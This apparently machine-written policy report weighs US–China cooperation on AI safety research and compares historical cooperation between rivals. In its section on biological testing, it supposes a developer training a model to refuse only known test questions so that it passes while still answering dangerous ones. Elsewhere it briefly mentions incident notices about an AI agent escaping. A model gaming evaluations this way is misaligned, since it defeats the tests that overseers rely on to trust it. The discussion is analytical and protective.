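Safety research can unintentionally improve capability. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, aims mainly to show whether a system is safe enough for its purpose. According to RAND, its discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made them more efficient but no safer. More efficient systems would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because export controls restrict the hardware they can buy. An official screening an interpretability paper before an exchange would be unlikely to spot such a use.

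### The risks Bucknall and colleagues identify

Ordinary rules for international research do little to catch these problems. Universities may have to check a foreign partner for military links and against sanctions lists, but Bucknall and colleagues found that few such checks cover the details of a particular technology. The 22 researchers, most of them at universities and think tanks, therefore looked at what could go wrong in four areas of technical safety work.

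Joint work could advance the most capable AI anywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could also help the rival more than the state that shares, which is the relative-gains worry again. The first risk can arise without the second. A discovery that improved American and Chinese models equally would leave the gap between them unchanged but could make both more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this might be a reason for a state not to do the research even on its own.

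Joint work could also expose secrets unrelated to AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, two countries would need detailed knowledge of each other's networks, which few governments would give a rival. A malicious partner could also use the work to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software the two sides build together.

### Why verification and protocols come out best

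Verification means checking a claim already made about an AI system. If a Chinese developer declares how much computation it used to train a model, a verification tool would confirm or refute the figure without showing how to use that computation more effectively. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to discover something new about a model, which may help whoever is trying to improve it.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a resolution set in advance, so the host knows roughly what the visitors will be able to see. AI inspectors could likewise have tools that measure only computation.

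Joint work on verification tools can still carry risks. Building a verification device into a chip could require deep knowledge of the chip's design, and inspectors counting processors in a data centre might also learn how its security works. A rival that helped write a tool could add a backdoor that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, though they say that methods for verifying computation are still at an early stage. American and Soviet scientists worked together on the similar problem of verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment.

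Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a laboratory's safety plan should contain. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models to write them. Even a standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, could describe how outsiders should check a laboratory's defences without revealing what those defences are.

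The main danger with protocols is political. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say that in practice this lets Chinese actors push standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such abuse the exception, but American negotiators would have reason to check a draft standard's commercial effects as well as its safety.

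Shared infrastructure looks riskier. Two countries could build a joint chip cluster for safety research that needs very large models, but a partner could also use the cluster to develop something harmful. Software for running evaluations is easier to share, because much of it works with any test and reveals little about a particular model.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas. They reasoned from how each technique works and from earlier cases of cooperation. They did not test how much sharing a verification tool or a set of evaluations would improve the recipients' models, and they don't claim to have settled which areas are most suitable. One of them, Scott Singer, also made some of the proposals for US–China work discussed earlier, so the paper is not fully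 independent support for starting small.

The paper also leaves the benefits of each area to future research. A protocol that repeats what every laboratory already does would leak nothing, but it would have no depth by Downs and colleagues' measure because it would not change what the laboratories do.

### What would change hands

An incident notice would state a few facts, such as when an agent escaped, which systems it reached and whether its developer has stopped it. The sensitive part is how the agent got in. If it used an unrepaired flaw, describing the flaw would show the recipient how to use it too, so the sender might leave that out at first. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss accidents that never reached the press, so notices would be most valuable for the accidents that a government is most tempted to hide.

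Sharing an evaluation method means giving the other side instructions for running a test. General advice on making tests reliable carries little risk, but techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are riskier to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and was useful to both testers and developers. An equally effective technique for getting a model to plan a cyberattack would be unwise to share with a rival.

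Sharing evaluation results shows a rival what a particular model can do. Americans can already test a Chinese model whose weights are public, as American government researchers did with DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only the developer can provide results for a model it has not released. Those results might reassure the rival, but they might also reveal how far behind it is or which weaknesses it could exploit.

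A safeguard against misuse is often a separate program that reads requests to a model and blocks dangerous ones. Two laboratories could compare how they design such filters without sharing the exact rules, which an attacker could study to get around the filters. Bucknall and colleagues say that working together to test these filters does not seem to carry the same risks as working together to test the models themselves.

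Alignment techniques, such as RLHF, train a model to behave as its developer intends. A recipient can use them to change its own models, and nobody can make sure that it does so only for safety. Verification tools are code or equipment for checking claims, and a recipient can use them without altering any model.

| What states could share | Benefit if shared | Leakage risk | Does sharing need the rival's participation? |
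|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Faster defence; less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Low, unless the notice describes an unrepaired flaw | Yes, because each side knows best about its own accidents |
| Evaluation methods | More reliable tests, and results that both sides can compare | Low for general procedures; high for ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | No to publish them; yes to get the rival's laboratories to use them |
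| Evaluation results | Earlier knowledge of dangerous models | Medium to high, depending on the ability and the detail | Yes for unreleased models; no for models with public weights |
| Safeguards against misuse | Fewer attackers able to exploit either country's models | Low for general designs; high for exact rules | No to publish them; yes to install them in the rival's models |
| Alignment techniques | Models that do what their developers intend | Often high, because the same training can improve performance | No to publish them; yes to apply them to the rival's models |
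| Verification tools | Promises that each side can check | Low for narrow checks on computation; higher for chip designs and inspections | Yes, because both sides have to trust the tools |

These ratings are judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess alignment techniques or misuse safeguards as separate areas, so the rating for alignment is based mostly on RAND's account of RLHF.

On these ratings, the United States needs China's participation most for incident notices and verification tools, which are also among the least likely to leak capability. It could publish an alignment technique without China, but sharing one carries the greatest risk. This pattern favors those who want cooperation to start small. Results for unreleased models are an exception, because they are sensitive and only the rival can supply them.

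Beijing would have to help develop verification tools, not just accept finished ones. It reportedly worries that Nvidia's chips may be tampered with, so it would be unlikely to trust an American monitoring device inside a Chinese data centre. Beijing would trust the device more if Chinese engineers helped to design it, but the Americans would then have to look harder for hidden flaws.

### Sharing a biological test without its answers

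Suppose an American institute wants to know whether a model helps an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. It recruits people with similar training and gives half of them the model and the other half only published literature. Everyone then attempts the same laboratory task with a harmless microbe. Thirty of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 without it.

The model seems to help, but with groups this small the difference could be luck. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 10 percentage points runs from about −2 to 22. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would have run from about 4 to 16, and the institute could have been fairly confident that the model made a difference.

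The institute could pass that lesson to a Chinese laboratory, along with advice on choosing a harmless microbe and on marking the results without knowing who had used the model. The laboratory could then run a much better test without anyone learning how to make a pathogen.

Now suppose the institute also has 200 written questions about the steps at which amateurs usually fail, with answers by experts. The answers amount to a troubleshooting guide, and even the questions alone show which steps are difficult. If the institute shared both with a developer, the developer could train a model on them to make it better at the dangerous task. It could also train the model to refuse only those 200 questions, so that the model passed the institute's test but still answered other dangerous questions.

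A government may be able to test a rival's model without handing over the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early evidence that testers can build secure environments that keep test data private. A Chinese model could answer the questions inside such an environment, and both governments would see only the result. Running the test over the internet on the developer's own servers would not keep the questions private, because the developer could record every one.

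Even the result of a safety test can show a developer how to make a model more dangerous. For example, a developer that submitted twenty versions of a model and got a precise score for each would learn which changes had increased the danger. Testers could limit how often a developer submits a model and report only whether it crossed an agreed threshold. The developer would learn much less from that than from a precise score.

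### Whether to avoid technical subjects

A RAND commentary is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues. It suggests that the "safer bet" may be to avoid technical cooperation and talk about subjects such as incident reporting and risk management. American and Chinese experts could also compare what they have learned from running safety institutes and their red lines, the points at which a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour call for greater concern.

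Americans might learn a lot from such talks. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers had discussed the idea but had not settled on a design. An American official could ask which accidents Chinese companies had to report and whether the reports proved useful.

Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols, but they rank verification research, which is plainly technical, among the easier areas for cooperation. A delegation could easily follow a ban on technical subjects, but the ban would exclude tools for checking how much computation a training run used, even though such tools probably have no effect on how capable a model is. MIRI's treaty would need these tools, as would any other agreement to slow frontier AI. Judging each item by what the recipient could do with it takes more work, and the delegation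 would need engineers who can recognise a sensitive detail before someone gives it away.

RAND returned to the subject in 2026. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a proposal for five lines of effort to keep open the option of working with China later, on the premise that this option serves American interests. Some preparation would need no contact with Beijing. For example, American officials could decide now, rather than during a crisis, which parts of a biological test they would be willing to share.

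### When safer models spread further

Safety work that transfers no capability can still be risky to share, because a rival might use its models more widely once they were safer. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Similarly, American policymakers refused to share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan partly because they feared that a government with better control over its nuclear weapons would keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger.

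Let *s* be the share of accidents per use that a safety technique prevents, and *d* the factor by which use grows because of it. The total number of accidents is then multiplied by

*d*(1 − *s*)

If the technique prevents half of all accidents but use triples, the formula gives 1.5, so accidents rise by 50 per cent. If it prevents nine in ten, use would have to grow more than tenfold before sharing it did more harm than good. The formula is biased towards sharing because it treats all accidents as equally bad. A model that had become reliable enough for an army to adopt, but not to use safely, could cause one accident worse than thousands of mistakes in customer service.

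This objection is much stronger for some goods in the table than for others. An incident notice or a check on computation does not make a model more reliable, so it gives a developer little reason to use the model more widely. A good evaluation may even lead a laboratory to hold a model back. The objection applies much more to alignment techniques, because commercial and military users both want a model that does what they ask. RAND warns that some nontechnical cooperation could also encourage wider use, for example when a well-designed risk framework makes an organisation more confident about using AI.

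It also matters whether the rival is waiting for better safety before it uses its models. DeepSeek released R1-0528 even though it was easy to jailbreak. If Chinese companies would release their models without better safeguards against misuse, *d* stays close to 1, and a better filter reduces the harm. But R1-0528 is only one example, and customers may become more demanding as they give AI agents more important work.

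A similar reply applies to capability. China's researchers are skilled and will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, so withholding one may only delay them. RAND accepts that this is partly true but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The reply is more convincing for safeguards that Chinese developers could easily copy from published research than for a new training method known only inside one laboratory.

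The objection is strongest for military use. Armed forces have good reason to wait until a system is dependable before they trust it with weapons or warnings of attack, so a method that made AI agents more reliable could lead China's military to use them sooner. Withholding the method is also risky, because a government that feared falling behind might use unreliable agents anyway. The United States could avoid much of this dilemma by starting with work that helps China detect failures, report them and keep people in control, and by leaving out methods that make an agent better at completing a mission.

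## What made voluntary cooperation between rivals last or lapse

Even when safety work is harmless to share, cooperation on it can fail because one side loses interest, cheats or walks out over an unrelated quarrel. Rivals have kept some joint arrangements going through decades of hostility and dropped others within weeks. People who favour cooperation tend to cite the arrangements that lasted, but those alone are poor evidence of why they lasted. Specialists may have run every success, for example, but that explains little if they also ran the failures.

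*Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. American money and the leadership of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, do not by themselves explain that success. The malaria campaign had both, and it failed because health workers could not get rid of enough mosquitoes.

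A fairer comparison includes arrangements that broke down as well as those that lasted. The smallpox campaign, the Cospas-Sarsat rescue satellites, the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and the yearly exchange of lists of nuclear facilities between India and Pakistan all lasted. Crisis lines between the United States and China went unanswered in two emergencies, a US–China pledge against commercial hacking ended in dispute, and the Arctic Council stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine. Several of these seven arrangements rest on binding agreements, so they also offer some evidence on whether legal force affects how long cooperation lasts.

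### Smallpox eradication

The smallpox campaign began with a Soviet proposal in 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, to eradicate the disease, which was then killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union had stayed out of WHO for most of the previous decade in protest at American influence there, and CSIS thinks it wanted to return with something bold. It also had a practical reason. It had stopped smallpox from spreading at home in 1936, but *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of a history of the campaign, records 537 Soviet cases between 1950 and 1957 and attributes them to infections brought in from Afghanistan and Iran.

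The assembly's resolutions created no legal duty. In 1958 delegates recommended that governments vaccinate their people and asked WHO's director-general to study the cost. Even so, *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes intense diplomatic negotiations over the Soviet proposal. In 1959 delegates voted unanimously to go ahead but provided almost no money. WHO put the cost of vaccinating everyone in the infected countries at about $98 million, and its planned smallpox budget for 1960 was about $191,000, or 0.2 per cent of that. Governments found it easy to agree to something that required little of them, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

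The United States regarded smallpox eradication as a Soviet project and preferred its own campaign against malaria. It came to support eradication in 1965, when President Johnson was looking for ways to repair the damage the Vietnam War had done to his country's image. An intensified smallpox campaign began in 1967. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979. The United States gave $32 million and more than 100 technical staff, and 40 other countries gave $28 million. The United States was already spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so its whole contribution cost about as much as two years of domestic control.

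An American, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization (WHO) campaign to eradicate smallpox. According to the World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016), WHO's director-general wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame if the campaign failed. Soviet leaders objected at first but later told Henderson that they had checked him out and trusted him. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, he raised the matter quietly with Soviet officials and they resolved it.

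A rule from 1958 may have made that conversation easier. Milton Siegel, a senior WHO official, had drafted a requirement that any vaccine accepted for the campaign be of acceptable quality. It applied to every donor, so WHO staff could test a Soviet batch without accusing Moscow of anything.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and eradication became official two years later. The campaign's main research centres were in Moscow and Atlanta, and it succeeded even though the Soviet and US governments suspected each other of misusing such research for biological weapons, as Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later said that Moscow had produced large quantities of smallpox virus for weapons. Eradication would have made such a weapon more dangerous,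 because countries stopped vaccinating. Moscow therefore had good reason to hide its other work with the virus, but little to gain by cheating on the vaccination campaign itself.

### Satellites that find people in distress

In the 1970s Canada, France and the United States were developing satellites that could locate the emergency beacons of ships and aircraft, and the Soviet Union was testing a similar system. According to *A little history*, by the French space agency CNES, the four countries agreed in November 1979 to use a combined system. It became known as Cospas-Sarsat, from the names of the Soviet and Western systems.

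The Cospas-Sarsat programme at first ran under memoranda of understanding between agencies, including the Soviet Ministry of Merchant Marine and the American agency responsible for weather satellites. It had been helping rescuers for almost six years when the governments replaced the latest memorandum with a binding treaty, *The International Cospas-Sarsat Programme Agreement*, in July 1988. The treaty therefore cannot have caused the programme's early success, though it may have helped the programme last.

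Under the treaty, the Soviet Union supplied two satellites with all their rescue equipment. The United States supplied two more, with receivers from France and repeaters from Canada. Each country decides what to contribute, all four share the common costs equally, and their council decides unanimously. A country can leave on a year's notice, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. The treaty's initial term was fifteen years, and it has renewed every five years since, so it renewed in August 2023, during the war in Ukraine, without any government having to approve an extension.

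Canada, France, Russia and the United States were all still parties to Cospas-Sarsat in February 2026, according to its *List of States & Organizations* (2026). Russia's invasion of Ukraine could easily have ended the programme, since the other three have all sent Ukraine weapons. When the programme's council met in October 2024, France's control centre was testing Russia's, which was due to test India's next, according to *國際衛星輔助搜救組織(Cospas-Sarsat)第 71 屆理事會議(CSC-71)* (祁, 翁 and 呂, 2025), written for Taiwan's port authority. Taiwan takes part under the name of a telecommunications company, so its engineers can work in the same programme as China's.

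Two more Russian satellites passed their tests in 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia's Meteor-M satellites to be engaged in Cospas-Sarsat int'l search and rescue* (2025). In October 2026 a Russian official chaired the Cospas-Sarsat council in Montreal, and American, Canadian and French delegations attended. SeaNews' *Об итогах 75-й сессия Совета Международной программы КОСПАС-САРСАТ* (2026), which relies on Russia's maritime agency, reports that the council decided to begin trial use of a new generation of beacons on 2 November.

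Dependence on Russia does not seem to be why the other members keep it in. In 2024 Russia had two working rescue payloads on its navigation satellites and two in testing, compared with 21 American and more than 20 European payloads. Its departure would be a nuisance and might leave fewer satellites in low orbit, but most of the system would keep working. Removing Russia would also take unusual effort, because the council needs its vote to decide anything.

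Since September 1982 the satellites have helped rescue at least 67,000 people, including 3,211 in 2024, according to Cospas-Sarsat (2026). Rescuers would have found some of them anyway. There were about 28 false alarms for every real emergency in 2024. These waste a lot of effort, but they also mean that operators in different countries handle each other's messages all the time.

Political conflict can still end cooperation on rescue work. The Barents Observer reports that Russia withdrew from a 2008 agreement on emergency preparedness and response in the Barents region, the last part of its cooperation there with the Nordic countries. The agreement covered similar work to Cospas-Sarsat, and the same war had damaged relations, so a humanitarian purpose is evidently not enough to keep rivals cooperating.

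### Warships and nuclear sites

American and Soviet warships often met at sea in the 1960s. They aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's bows, and aircraft from both sides flew low over the other's decks. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

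The agreement is binding, although it usually gets less attention than the famous arms control treaties. In *Coop. In Great Power Rivalry* (2023), the historian Melvyn Leffler includes it among the treaties between the two powers. In American law it was an executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to vote on it.

Neither navy had to give up a ship or pay for anything. Both agreed not to simulate attacks on the other's vessels, to signal their manoeuvres and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. They never agreed on a minimum distance between ships, which the Soviets had wanted, and left that to captains' judgement. Senior officers from both sides met once a year to review the year's incidents. Captains who had been harassed could send their photographs to these reviews, and admirals had a reason to discipline their own officers before the other side complained.

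Published American estimates put dangerous incidents between the US and Soviet navies at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably contributed to the fall, because the Soviet navy was growing during those years and the fleets had plenty of chances to meet. The agreement survived a tense confrontation in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the two sides quarrelled over the social events at the yearly review meeting and postponed it, but the navies later resumed the reviews.

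India and Pakistan have an even simpler arrangement. Rajiv Gandhi and Zia ul-Haq agreed orally in 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations. Their governments signed a binding agreement in December 1988, and it came into force in 1991. Every 1 January, they exchange lists of their nuclear sites and the sites' coordinates. The first exchange was in 1992, and the 35th was in January 2026. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the Mumbai attacks of 2008 and several days of air and missile strikes in May 2025.

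Officials hand over the lists in both capitals on the same day, so neither country has to go first. The exchange is public, but the lists are secret and nobody can be sure they are complete. After the first exchange, analysts reported suspicions that each side had left out an enrichment plant. A government that omits a site keeps it hidden but gives up its promised protection.

It is hard to say what the exchange has achieved. Neither country is known to have deliberately attacked the other's nuclear sites, but neither did so before 1988, and the risk of spreading radiation across a shared border is a strong deterrent on its own. The exchange may have lasted because it requires so little of either government. It does at least continue in years when the two governments have almost no other official dealings.

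### Calls that nobody answered

In 1998 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. That year their defence ministers also signed an agreement to consult on safety at sea, which set up meetings but few rules. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. In the first hours, American diplomats and officers struggled to get anybody senior in Beijing to take or return their calls.

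The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone line of their own in 2008. It too failed on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A few months later the Pentagon said China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior-level defence talks since 2021. The two countries' defence chiefs did not speak again until April 2024.

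Each side had contributed little more than equipment to the crisis lines, and neither had publicly accepted a duty to answer. By not answering, Beijing could show anger and perhaps gain time while its leaders agreed on what to say. Chinese officers have also long argued that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American aircraft to operate near China's coast. RAND has a similar fear that safety technology could encourage China to use AI more recklessly. American and Soviet warships had followed each other around the world, so both navies benefited from rules. China had less to gain from them because its aircraft and ships did not regularly patrol off California.

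Even friendly emergency contacts often fail to respond. Cospas-Sarsat's control centres regularly send test messages to the national offices that pass on distress alerts. In 2024, about 22 per cent of the 165 offices they tested answered fewer than half of the messages or none. These tests identify unresponsive offices before a real emergency. Offices that signed an agreement with their control centre have generally responded better afterwards, though those willing to sign may have been more diligent anyway.

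### The pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The US government had pushed for the promise and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The pledge had no legal force and did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Each side was to restrain its hackers and respond to the other's requests for help with investigations, and ministers were to review progress twice a year.

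FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed to be Chinese. It counted more than 60 successful intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

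In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The Chinese government denied the accusations. By then the two countries were also fighting a trade war, and the theft of technology was one of the American government's main complaints.

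Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat on any AI agreement, could cite this record. But Chinese intrusions seem to have become rarer for two or three years, perhaps because Beijing expected sanctions if it was caught. The pledge also had a basic flaw, which was that it banned theft only for commercial purposes. An investigator who finds a stolen aircraft design on a Chinese server may be unable to tell whether a ministry wanted it for an air force or an airline.

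### The Arctic Council after February 2022

Canada promoted an Arctic Council, and eight countries with Arctic territory, including the United States and Russia, founded it with a non-binding declaration in 1996. They agreed to leave military security out of its work. Members paid for their own scientists to study pollution, wildlife and climate, and made decisions by consensus. The eight countries also negotiated three binding agreements through the council, covering search and rescue, oil spills and scientific access.

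The Arctic Council kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But on 3 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members stopped attending. Russia held the rotating chair, and they said they would not travel there for meetings. In June they resumed work without Russia on about 70 of roughly 130 projects. Norway took over the chair in 2023, and in early 2024 the expert groups began to meet online again with Russians taking part. The council had lapsed as a forum for officials and ministers, but its technical work had partly recovered.

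Russia's partners left because they did not want to be seen cooperating with a government that had just invaded its neighbour. Nobody had accused Russia of cheating on the council's projects.

### The seven cases compared

The table rates the seven cases against conditions that could plausibly make cooperation last. Benefit from routine use means the arrangement is useful on an ordinary day. Visible compliance means each side can tell whether the other is keeping its promises. Status is symmetrical if both sides have the same duties and an equal say. The ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

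| Condition | Smallpox | Cospas-Sarsat | Incidents at Sea | India–Pakistan lists | US–China lines | 2015 hacking pledge | Arctic Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from routine use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Low gain from cheating | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Visible compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specialists in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
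| Neutral host | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Separation from other disputes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Symmetrical status | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Binding form | No | Since 1988 | Yes | Yes | No duty to answer | No | No |
| Outcome | Completed | Lasted | Lasted | Lasted | Unanswered | Disputed | Suspended, then partly resumed |

Separation from other disputes is the only condition that matches the outcomes exactly, but it is little use for prediction. Observers usually learn that an arrangement is separate from politics only after it survives a political crisis. In 2021, most observers would have rated the Arctic Council as highly on separation as Cospas-Sarsat, because the Council's founders had excluded military matters and it had survived the annexation of Crimea.

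A neutral host seems to matter less than advocates of cooperation suggest. WHO mattered to the smallpox campaign because it let American and Soviet experts work in countries that might have turned either of them away. But the American and Soviet navies met without a host, as India and Pakistan do now. Cospas-Sarsat moved its secretariat to Montreal in 2005, according to CNES's *Key milestones*, and Canada is a member of the programme and an American ally. A host is probably most useful when the work takes place in other countries or when somebody has to check both sides' contributions.

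Specialists ran three of the four arrangements that lasted, as well as the Arctic Council's projects. CSIS credits the success against smallpox partly to the relative independence of health experts, and their quiet handling of the faulty vaccine supports that. But specialists are independent only as long as politicians allow it. Arctic scientists from seven countries stopped meeting Russians in 2022 when their governments told them to.

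The gain from cheating explains well why the hacking pledge failed. China could profit from stolen designs and had a fair chance of escaping detection, conditions under which cooperation in the repeated game described earlier tends to break down. The Arctic Council stopped even though it had no such problem. An arrangement between rivals can fail because one of them cheats or because a quarrel elsewhere makes cooperation embarrassing. Measures against one danger may do nothing about the other, as better monitoring could have helped the hacking pledge but would not have kept the Arctic Council open.

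Russia's war is the closest comparison for quarrels of that kind, because it affected Cospas-Sarsat and the Arctic Council at the same time. Both were useful, technical and fairly equal. But sailors could have died within days if governments had switched off part of Cospas-Sarsat's rescue system, whereas a study of Arctic pollution could wait. Cospas-Sarsat also attracted less publicity, since few voters have heard of its council and its delegates did not have to visit Russia.

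Cooperation also seems to be more durable when it continues by default and stopping it takes a deliberate decision. The rescue satellites keep relaying signals, and the treaty renews itself, unless somebody acts. By contrast, the Arctic Council needed ministers and officials to travel to meetings, and a crisis line needs somebody to answer it. India and Pakistan come close to this default by exchanging their lists on a fixed date, so in a bad year neither government has to explain why it is dealing with the other.

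Cospas-Sarsat, the naval agreement and the India–Pakistan lists, three of the four arrangements in the table that lasted, had become binding, so they are not successes of purely voluntary cooperation. None of the three arrangements that lapsed imposed a legal duty that would have prevented the breakdown.

Legal force is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to last. The smallpox campaign reached its goal without it, and Cospas-Sarsat was saving lives under memoranda between agencies before it had a treaty. Russia left the Barents agreement even though it was a formal agreement between governments. States may be more willing to sign binding terms when they already expect an arrangement to last, so a treaty may reflect durability more than cause it. The automatic renewal in the Cospas-Sarsat treaty and the year's notice required for withdrawal probably help, but two governments could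 write similar terms into a non-binding arrangement.

These conditions favour monthly meetings at which American and Chinese AI testers compare methods, though a quarrel over Taiwan could still end the meetings. A promise to disclose AI accidents would be about as hard to check as the hacking pledge. A line that officials used only in an emergency would have the same weakness as the lines of 2001 and 2023. Officials could reduce this weakness by sending routine notices and test messages, as the rescue services do.

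### How much seven cases can prove

Chance alone could produce some of these patterns. There are 35 ways to choose four cases out of seven, so a condition that held in four cases but had nothing to do with durability would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly the four that lasted, as separation from other disputes does. With eight such conditions, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (34/35)⁸, or about one in five. Binding form holds in three cases. If it had nothing to do with durability, the chance that all three would be among those that lasted is 4 in 35, or about one in nine.

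Even these figures overstate success, because the cases are not a random sample. They are well known and well documented, and quiet failures leave fewer records than successes do. The people who rated the cases also already knew how each one ended. "Lasted" covers very different achievements, from ending a deadly disease to 35 exchanges of lists that may not have changed anyone's plans. The US–China lines have lasted only in the sense that the equipment is still there.

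These cases are more reliable for ruling claims out than for showing that a condition usually helps, which would require many more cases. The Arctic Council alone shows that useful work, specialists and equal status do not guarantee that cooperation will last. The smallpox campaign alone shows that a rival's money and vaccine can achieve a great deal without a treaty.

Researchers could find agreements that lapsed by starting from a complete list of agreements and rating each one before looking up what happened to it. The eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation that the United States and the Soviet Union signed between 1972 and 1974 would make a good first sample. They covered subjects from health to energy, and the two governments signed them under similar conditions. The United States let several of them expire in the early 1980s, after the Polish government imposed martial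 law, so the sample includes failures without researchers having to select for them.

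## Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Many supporters of starting small hope that exchanging testing advice will lead to larger agreements. In The National Interest's plan for a joint AI safety institute, for example, a treaty would follow "as trust builds". But states may keep easy promises without ever making harder ones.

The political scientist Ernst Haas based the idea of spillover on events in Western Europe. His *International Integration* describes how a joint task expands when the participants find they cannot achieve their original aim without taking on more. In 1952 six countries created a common market for coal and steel. Coal and steel have to travel, so the market worked badly unless governments also dealt with transport. By 1958 the same six had founded the European Economic Community, which covered the rest of their economies.

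Spillover can have causes other than practical need. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain that national officials who keep meeting in working groups may get used to solving problems together. Businesses that benefit from one joint policy may ask for another, and the staff of a joint institution have reasons to want it to grow.

Haas at first expected this process to be automatic. But in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, effectively paralysed the Community, and in the mid-1970s Haas called his own theory obsolete. The theory regained support when European integration sped up again in the 1980s. Haas had already written that there was "nothing inevitable" about spillover, because governments may see where a joint task is leading and pull back. He found spillover weaker in defence than in trade, and weaker between countries with very different political systems.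 Both findings are discouraging for cooperation between the United States and China. He also thought that some tasks, such as agreeing on road signs, were too trivial to lead to further cooperation.

Haas was writing about states that hand power to a central authority, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to do. The claim that matters for AI is the more modest one that solving one practical problem creates a need to solve the next and provides the people and habits for doing so.

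### How to tell spillover from a thaw

The alternative explanation is that better political relations produce both the small agreement and the large one. Suppose relations between two states improve, and their diplomats start work on a modest exchange and a treaty at the same time. If the exchange takes one year to negotiate and the treaty takes four, the exchange will come three years earlier even if it contributes nothing to the treaty.

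The order of the two agreements is therefore weak evidence that the small one led to the large one. It is more useful to know whether relations had already improved before the small agreement, and whether the large one involved the same people and methods. The best evidence for spillover would be a large agreement that needed something the small one had produced.

### Antarctica

The International Geophysical Year (IGY), a programme of joint research on the Earth, ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958 and involved around 70 countries, according to the UK Antarctic Heritage Trust's *What was the International Geophysical Year?* *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007) traces it to both national and scientific interests. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked in Antarctica. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of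 the claims overlapped. To get the research done, the participants agreed informally that nothing they did there during the IGY would affect any country's claim.

In December 1959 the same twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, lets members inspect each other's stations, and sets aside the dispute over claims, much as the informal rule had. It also preserves the freedom of research practised during the IGY.

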